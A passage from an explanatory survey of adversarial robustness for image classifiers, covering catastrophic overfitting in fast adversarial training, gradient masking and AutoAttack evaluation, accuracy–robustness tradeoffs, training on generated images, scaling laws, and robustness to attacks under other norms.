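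They measured the change with gradient alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point in the perturbation set, averaged over images. A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, as they would if the loss were linear, and 0 means they are at right angles. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the original image no longer gave useful information about the rest of the set.

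A tiny network with one layer of four image filters collapsed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find a filter responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it gives the network more varied perturbations, including ones in the interior of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with ten-step PGD but pushed every final perturbation to a corner of the box, where each pixel value moves by the full ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so training did not need interior points. They argued instead that the random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate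 over shorter distances. When they stopped both runs before any collapse, plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start, at 45.35% against 45.60%.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))]

Here η is a random point in the perturbation set and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network now pays for making the loss non-linear near the training images. The following CIFAR-10 results come from runs without early stopping, under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts:

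| Training method | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | Robust, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| Free, m = 8 | 77.92% | 45.90% | 48.10% | 0.00% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

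GradAlign prevented the collapse at both limits, but it has to differentiate through a gradient, which makes training take about three times as long as with FGSM. FGSM training already takes about twice as long as ordinary training, so GradAlign loses most of FGSM's speed advantage over seven-step PGD. Two-step PGD was simpler than GradAlign and slightly more robust at 8/255, though some of its runs collapsed at 16/255.

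Collapse is also hard to predict from one dataset to another. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, plain FGSM training kept 20.6% robust accuracy at ε = 6/255, while the version with a random start collapsed to 0.1%. *SORA* (2026) surveys later methods, which use larger random noise without clipping, adapt the step size, or reuse perturbations from earlier in training.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every 25 batches and found that the collapse took only 75 batches. In a similar run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A network using a running average of the weights from recent updates stayed robust throughout.

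Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, but robustness fell by 69–77%. Minimizing the loss would therefore do almost nothing to move the weights back. This fits the earlier account, because the training loss only measures performance on one-step examples.

The proposed fix is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan applied it to a one-step method with extra terms that keep the outputs on clean and attacked images similar. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% but takes about twice as long.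 Four runs are too few to rule out a substantial collapse rate, and resets could not rescue plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually lost its robustness too.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another interpretation, closer to label leaking. It compares the collapse to a backdoor, a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this account, the FGSM perturbation acts as the trigger, and the network responds to it instead of to the picture.

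### Gradient masking

A collapsed network can seem very robust when tested with a weak attack. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse, while ten-step PGD broke the same network. This is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist near the inputs, but the network's gradients no longer lead an attack to them.

Some defences mask gradients by design, for example by rounding every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classification. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient through it is zero and PGD doesn't move from its starting point. But a perturbation that pushes enough pixels over a rounding threshold can still fool the classifier.

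Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three ways in which defences do this and found an attack for each:

- **Missing or incorrect gradients**, as with rounding. The attacker runs the defence normally on the forward pass but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. For rounding, the approximation can simply be the identity function, since the output is close to the input.
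- **Random gradients**, from defences that randomly alter the image or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients**, from defences that process the image through a long loop. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" re-tested nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when the defences were used on their own, and broke the seventh partially.

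PGD training was one of the two exceptions. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it masked gradients, and the CIFAR-10 network trained with it kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). The other exception, cascade adversarial training, added stored examples from an earlier network but used only one-step attacks on the network being trained. That network kept 15% accuracy at about half that ε.

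They also listed warning signs that an evaluation has gone wrong. The evaluation is suspect if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss. It is also suspect if a larger ε doesn't help the attacker, or if an attacker with no limit ever fails. Any of these signs means the attack is probably stuck. Their absence is weaker evidence that the evaluation is sound, because a defence can mask gradients in other ways.

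### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Defenders who choose and tune their own attacks can easily choose weak ones, even by accident. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove most of that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy**, the adaptive version of PGD described in the previous section.
2. **Targeted Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR)**, which tries to make the network output one particular wrong label at a time.
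3. **Targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB)**, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between the correct label and a chosen wrong one.
4. **Square Attack**, which randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs.

The second attack addresses a simple form of masking. Suppose a network gives three labels scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct. The cross-entropy is about 0.14. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the cross-entropy becomes so small that a computer rounds its gradient to zero. The basic DLR loss divides one difference between scores by another:

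DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label. The result is −0.5 both before the multiplication (−2/4) and after it (−200/400), so the attack still works.

Targeted attacks can also find failures that untargeted ones miss. On a network by Alayrac and colleagues, robust accuracy was 62.03% under untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and 56.27% under the targeted version. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients and so covers cases where they are useless. For this reason, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) treats AutoAttack results as unlikely to reflect gradient masking.

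According to the review *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. PGD training again held up well. Under targeted Auto-PGD, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.28%, about 1.5 points below the figure they had reported.

RobustBench, a public ranking that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, always give the same output for the same image, and do not run an optimisation loop when classifying. These rules exclude the main kinds of defence that Athalye and colleagues had broken. They may also exclude a defence that works, but testers could not reliably distinguish it from a broken one using a fixed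 set of attacks.

### Whether AutoAttack is still strong enough

Recent tests suggest that AutoAttack remains hard to beat under an ℓ∞ limit. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used 17 robust networks to choose combinations of newer attacks, then tested those combinations on 13 others. Their ℓ∞ combination used 12,000 forward and backward passes per image and was on average 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack, which used at most about 6,700. In Pan's comparison, a second suite of attacks gave results within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's for all but one of 22 CIFAR-10 training methods, and AutoAttack was the stronger test for that one.

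AutoAttack did worse under an ℓ2 limit, where the combinations of Scionis and colleagues lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. For one ImageNet network trained for ℓ∞ robustness, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combinations. On the four CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, the two tests differed by at most 0.1 points. AutoAttack may therefore be least reliable when it tests a network under a different norm from the one used in training.

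Testing at a single value of ε can also mislead. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ limit ε on ImageNet, each of the ten networks moved at least two places in the ranking. They recommend plotting robust accuracy against ε instead of reporting one number.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports other problems with AutoAttack, whose perturbations can be easy to detect and whose results depend on image resolution. The attack also reduces nearly all ordinarily trained models to below 10% accuracy, which makes their robustness hard to compare. This is a reason to use weaker attacks when comparing ordinary models, but not when testing a defence.

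Gradient masking is still the harder problem. Scionis and colleagues combined only attacks that use gradients, so their comparison cannot show how well AutoAttack handles defences that mask them. *Auto-ART* describes work by Li and colleagues showing that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates. It also describes work by Kassis and colleagues on diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it before classification. Earlier evaluations had computed the gradients incorrectly and given the attacker only one random trial, which made the defence look stronger than it was.

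## What robustness costs in accuracy, data and computation

Even with a strong attack for the inner maximisation, the outer minimisation still has to find weights that classify the attacked images correctly, and networks with such weights usually do worse on ordinary images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost about eight points of clean accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. More training images and larger networks reduce it, but training then takes more computation.

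### Accurate features and robust features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the loss of accuracy may be inherent, because an accurate classifier and a robust one can depend on different features of the data. They construct an artificial problem in which each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y in, say, 95% of examples and −y in the rest. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

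Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label. The average of the weak features then has a mean of −0.03y, and the classifier that relies on it is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always close to +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

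Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in their data model, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p), where p is the share of examples in which the strong feature matches the label. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19%.

The factor of 19 comes from examples in which the strong and weak features disagree. In unaltered data, they disagree mostly in the 5% of examples where the strong feature is wrong, so a classifier is more accurate if it follows the weak ones. Under attack, they disagree mostly in the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations, so each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers its accuracy under attack by 19 points. More data would not help,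 because the limit applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

On real datasets, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, because the attacked images served as extra training data. With the full datasets, it lowered clean accuracy.

### Separated classes

The classes in this artificial problem overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes of real images do too in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ norm. An attacker with a limit of 0.031 could make two images identical only if they were within 0.062 of each other. Differently labelled images in MNIST were also more than twice the attacker's limit apart, as were those in a set of house-number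 photographs and a subset of ImageNet after the group set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images.

If the classes are at least 2r apart, giving each image the label of the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. A cat image altered by less than r is still less than r from the cats and more than r from everything else. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these datasets, and they attribute it to current training methods. The robust methods they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout to two of them narrowed the gaps and improved both clean and robust accuracy.

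However, the rule measures the distance to every image that could belong to a class, including images that nobody has collected. The proof shows that a good classifier exists but doesn't show how to learn it from a finite training set. Tsipras and colleagues had also anticipated this reply, noting that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may owe some of their accuracy to fragile features and will lose that accuracy when adversarial training makes those features unusable.

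### TRADES and its weight β

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the trainer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It separates two ways of failing under attack. The network may already be wrong about the unaltered image, or it may be right but close enough to changing its answer that an attacker can push it over. The TRADES loss has one term for each:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ]

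Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, the attacker seeks the change that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the unaltered image, whether or not the original output was correct. The weight β sets how much inconsistency counts relative to ordinary errors.

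For example, take two networks that each choose between two labels:

| | Probability of correct label, unaltered | Probability of correct label, attacked | TRADES loss, β = 1 | TRADES loss, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| Network B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

With β = 1, training prefers the more confident network A. With β = 5, it prefers the steadier network B.

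A larger β doesn't always increase robustness. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports results at several values of β for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 2 to 6 steadily lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and fell to 70.69% with β = 6, so raising β from 3 to 6 lowered both measures. Earlier work had found β = 5 best for wide residual networks, the usual architecture for this task.

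### Why robustness takes more data

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can require far more examples than learning an accurate one. Their simplest setting uses a linear classifier to separate two classes of normally distributed data. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. The learner multiplies each training image by its label and averages the results to get the classifier's weights.

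With a single training image, each weight is 1 plus noise of typical size 5. The errors in the 10,000 weights mostly cancel in the classifier's score, so it labels new images correctly more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁, and the errors don't cancel in ‖w‖₁ because it sums the weights' absolute values. The noise raises ‖w‖₁ from 10,000 to about 40,700. With ε = 0.5, the average margin falls from 10,000 to about −10,000, and the attack nearly always succeeds.

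Averaging 25 training images reduces the noise in each weight to 1. The average margin under attack is then about 4,200, and the classifier withstands the attack more than 99.9% of the time. Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning algorithm can avoid the need for more data. In their setting, one example is enough to train an accurate classifier, but the number needed to train a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels.

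The shortage of training data can be severe even when a perfect robust classifier exists, and Yang and colleagues argue that one does exist for standard datasets. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. In each problem, one easily altered feature reveals the label, so a learner can also reach 100% clean accuracy. But at the training-set sizes the paper's theorem covers, every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family, little better than guessing between two labels.

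A shortage of data also affects how training proceeds. In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines late in training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays stable during this decline. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting is gradual and occurs even when the simulated attack is strong. The network keeps getting better at resisting PGD on its training images, but less of that resistance carries over to new images. Cevher's PGD-trained network, for example, had lost some of its robust accuracy by the end of training.

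The simplest remedy is early stopping, though it doesn't supply the missing data. The trainer sets aside some images, regularly measures robust accuracy on them, and keeps the version of the network that did best. Wu and colleagues describe a common recipe that uses 1,024 held-out images and a 40-step PGD attack.

### Generated training images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Diffusion models can generate millions more in the same style, and Huang and colleagues call training on these images arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. They compile the following CIFAR-10 results for wide residual networks. The first number in each name is the network's depth in layers, and the second is its width multiplier.

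| Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | 28-10 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | 28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

All the runs with generated images lasted longer than the run without them, and the run with 50 million images also used a much larger network, so the images don't account for all of the improvement. Training length seems to matter less, since doubling it with 1 million images added only 0.6 points of robust accuracy.

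Wu and colleagues controlled the comparison better by using the same vision transformer and training length each time. Trained on real images alone, the model scored 77.16% on clean images and 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. Training on a mixture with 90% generated images raised these scores to 94.40% and 73.77%. Generated images alone gave similar results, at 94.41% and 73.56%. Vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so other networks may gain less.

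The size of the gain is surprising because the generator learned from the same 50,000 images. Huang and colleagues suspect that the quality of the generated images, the usual explanation, isn't the main factor. Generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and networks trained on them concentrate the information they use in fewer dimensions.

Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model as a teacher. They added a term to the training loss that pushes the classifier's hidden activations on an attacked image toward the diffusion model's activations on a slightly noisy copy of the original. Without generated images, this raised clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. For a vision transformer already trained with 50 million generated images, it raised robust accuracy only from 71.31% to 72.03%. The generated images and the added loss term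 probably supply some of the same information.

### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how much larger networks and more generated images could improve robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values are better.

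They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images. Their main version is equivalent to

L(N, D) = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + FID)ᵛ/Dᵇ + E(1 + FID)ᵘ

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants that they fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third doesn't depend on either, so it sets a floor on the loss. Worse images raise the floor and make each additional image less useful. The formula also predicted results for two image generators left out of the fitting, but it fitted poorly when the group included the worst generator. A more complicated formula handled all of them and gave similar conclusions.

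Training these networks took about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. According to the formula, N and D should increase at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in computation should go to a network about ten times as large and about ten times as many images. By this rule, the previous best network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the number of images used to train it. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights to 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point better than the previous best. With more computation and 500 million training samples, they reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

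The formula predicts that accuracy on attacked images will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on attacked images would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. This estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion from their best network, which used a little over 10²¹ operations, and it assumes that training methods and network designs stay the same. It is better evidence that scaling current methods is impractical than that 90% is a hard limit.

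To test whether the limit was real, the researchers examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three researchers and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three researchers also labelled the originals. Human accuracy averaged 25 points lower on the attacked versions. Assuming that people would correctly label the other 7,371 images, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

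Some of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. The rest were too ambiguous to identify. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

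The study is small, and the raters were not independent of the project. AutoAttack had also selected the images to fool the network, so the 90% figure does not measure how well people would withstand attacks designed to fool them. Still, the invalid images complicate Yang and colleagues' argument. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far apart, but if a change of 8/255 can make people see a horse as a different animal, some possible images of different classes are much closer together. Under the min-max objective, the network would then be trained to label the altered picture a horse even though people no longer see one.

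### Records and the remaining accuracy gap

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of undefended models. The most robust CIFAR-10 entry under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. It dates from 2024 and adds a step after training that removes small variations in the network's hidden activations. Wu and colleagues' largest vision transformer has nearly the same robust accuracy, 74.97%, and its clean accuracy is about two points higher, at 95.76%.

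To separate the cost of adversarial training from differences in network design, Bunzel matched each model with an undefended one of the same architecture, or of a similar architecture if no exact match had a published accuracy. Adversarial training reduced average clean accuracy on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches only |
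|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points | −7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points | −13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points | −8.52 points |

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but the dataset has 100 classes instead of 10 and a tenth as many training images per class. The accuracy gap is much larger on CIFAR-100, which suggests that its size depends heavily on the task.

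These averages include models going back to 2018 and overstate the loss of accuracy for recent ones. The mean clean accuracy of new CIFAR-10 entries rose from 84.56% in 2020 to 91.42% in 2024. Undefended wide residual networks similar to the record holder score about 95% to 96%, only about two points higher than it does. But those networks were trained with older recipes that didn't use generated images, and a modern recipe might raise their accuracy too. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model of any design scores 99.5%, which is 5.9 points above the record holder.

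The strongest ImageNet result is in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), for which Wang, Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer with about a billion weights on more than a billion captioned web images. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. Bunzel's comparison does not include this model. The best robust accuracy listed there is 62.12%, and the best undefended ImageNet model has 91.0% clean accuracy.

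Wang and colleagues reduced the computation this required by doing most of the training on shrunken images with a two-step attack, then finishing with a short period at full resolution with a three-step attack. They estimate that using full resolution and the stronger attack throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation. Even so, their training took about 12 times as much computation as training the previous best model.

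Clean and robust accuracy rose together as the training data grew. A vision transformer trained only on standard ImageNet scored 74.8% on clean images and 54.7% under a 20-step PGD attack. When Wang and colleagues added a larger labelled collection but kept the number of training samples the same, the scores rose to 75.8% and 56.1%. Longer training and 400 million web images raised them to 80.5% and 62.2%. If there is a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, these networks were still far from reaching it.

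## Attacks of a kind not used in training

The robust accuracies so far come mostly from tests that use the same norm and limit as training, but real attackers have no reason to keep to either. The min-max objective covers only the perturbations in the set S, so even a perfect solution would guarantee nothing against an unseen attack, one of a kind that the network did not face in training. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture changes that leave an image looking the same to a person. They used an ℓ∞ limit but called better measures of visual similarity an important subject for future research.

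### The geometry of two limits

The perturbations whose norm is within a given limit form a region called a ball, and its shape depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, while an ℓ2 ball is round. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5, and neither the ℓ2 ball of that radius nor the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains the other.

A perturbation at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball changes all 3,072 values by 8/255. Its ℓ2 length is √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker can change only 254 values by 8/255, but can also change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times what the ℓ∞ limit allows. Training under the ℓ∞ limit therefore prepares a network for small changes to all the values but not for large changes to a few of them.

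Enlarging the ℓ∞ box to contain the ℓ2 ball doesn't solve the problem, because the limit would have to be 0.5, and a change of that size can turn any picture grey.

A network can still resist some perturbations outside the set used in training. The geometry gives no guarantee there, so this robustness has to be measured. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a CIFAR-10 network under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03. Its robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 0.5 was 57.3%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ1 attacks with a limit of 12, enough to turn four black pixels white, its accuracy was only 16.0%.

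Changing the limit matters even when the norm stays the same. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at several ℓ∞ limits and tested each with 20-step PGD:

| Training limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.00% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 28.68% |
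| 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 43.10% |
| Several limits, with ε as an input | 93.85% | 80.49% | 45.16% |

The 8/255 ball contains the 2/255 ball, so training at the larger limit also protects against attacks within the smaller one, but less well than training at the smaller limit directly. The last row is Hou and Liu's own method, a network that takes ε as an extra input and adjusts its hidden activations accordingly. Whoever runs the network has to guess the strength of the attack, although Hou and Liu report that the network tolerates wrong guesses. The method is also less reliable on harder data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a wide network of this kind scored 21.82% at 8/255, against 39.61% for one trained only at that limit.

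### The MNIST network under ℓ2 attacks

Mądry and colleagues also tested their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network with ℓ2 attacks. They reported quite good accuracy even at an ℓ2 limit of 4.5, where the changes were large enough to confuse people. Later tests showed that the attack was too weak, so the reported accuracy overstated how well robustness carried over from one norm to the other.

Early doubts came from a public competition to attack the network, in which attackers had to stay within the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit and used an attack that favours a small ℓ1 norm. Their adversarial examples transferred to the network and had little visible distortion, despite large changes to some pixels. Another simple way around the defence, described in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), is to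 rotate a digit by 20° before running a gradient attack. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) gives an example of an attack that improved with more computation. To make the network read a 0 as a 5, the attack needed a perturbation of ℓ2 length 4.4 after 1,000 iterations, but only 2.1 after 10,000.

The most thorough test came from Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They attacked the published network with many methods and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The median ℓ2 length of these perturbations was 1.4, about the same as turning two blank pixels fully to ink. The results of Mądry and colleagues had implied a median above 5, and an undefended network had a median of 1.1.

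At an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, the network kept 88% accuracy under a PGD attack but only 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses the network's decisions but not its gradients. All the ℓ2 attacks together reduced accuracy to 35%. When the attacker could change any 12 pixels by any amount, accuracy was 0%, below the undefended network's 19%, so ℓ∞ training had made the network more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

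*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) traces the gap between the two kinds of attack to the thresholds in the network's first layer. One of its filters computes roughly ReLU(0.6 · (x − 0.3)) for a pixel value x. A blank pixel has x = 0, and an ℓ∞ attacker can raise it only to 0.3, where the filter's output is still 0. An ℓ2 attacker with a limit of 2 can raise four blank pixels to 1, which raises the filter's output for each from 0 to 0.42. But the filter is flat below 0.3, so its gradient there is zero and PGD cannot use it to find which pixels to raise. This problem, called gradient masking, affects ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks even though ℓ∞ PGD works properly on the same network.

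Tramèr and Boneh trained their own network on ℓ∞ attacks and found the same pattern. At an ℓ2 limit of 2, its accuracy was 78.1% under PGD and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack. They consider it unfair to criticise the original network for overfitting to ℓ∞ attacks, since it does what it was trained to do.

The problem extends beyond MNIST. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of their input space, and Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) used this property to design an attack in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. Within one region, finding the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label is a convex problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. Their attack solves this problem in several hundred regions near the image and keeps the smallest perturbation it finds. The results showed that PGD and other standard attacks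 overestimate the ℓ2 robustness of ℓ∞-trained networks, in some cases by a large margin.

### When resisting one attack means failing against another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some problems, training on several kinds of attack cannot make a model robust to all of them, because each kind of robustness requires different features. They used the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature that predicts the label correctly in, say, 95% of examples and 10,000 weak features.

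As before, an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.06 can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 2 can reverse the strong feature from +1 to −1, which uses up the whole limit, but reversing all the weak features would take an ℓ1 norm of 10,000 × 0.06 = 600. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker and fails against the ℓ1 attacker, while a classifier that averages the weak features does the opposite.

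The proof covers every possible classifier. When the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of an example with label +1, the strong feature still usually points to +1, but the weak features now usually point to −1. When the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of an example with label −1, the result follows exactly the same distribution. The classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, but their correct labels differ, so its robust accuracies against the two attackers can add up to at most 100%. The strong-feature classifier, for instance, could get 95% against the ℓ∞ attacker and 5% against the ℓ1 attacker. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier beats one that ignores the image and always gives the same label.

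Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations or shifts of the image. Shifting an image by up to three pixels in each direction can put the strong feature in any of 49 positions, where it is hard to distinguish from the weak features around it. A classifier that ignores those positions loses the one feature that resists ℓ∞ attacks.

These data are far simpler than photographs, and Tramèr and Boneh say their theorems need not mean the conflict is inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that real networks learn superficial features that behave similarly.

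### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh generalised adversarial training in two ways to measure the conflict on real images. The "max" strategy runs every attack on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss. The "avg" strategy trains on all the results equally. Both take longer with each added attack.

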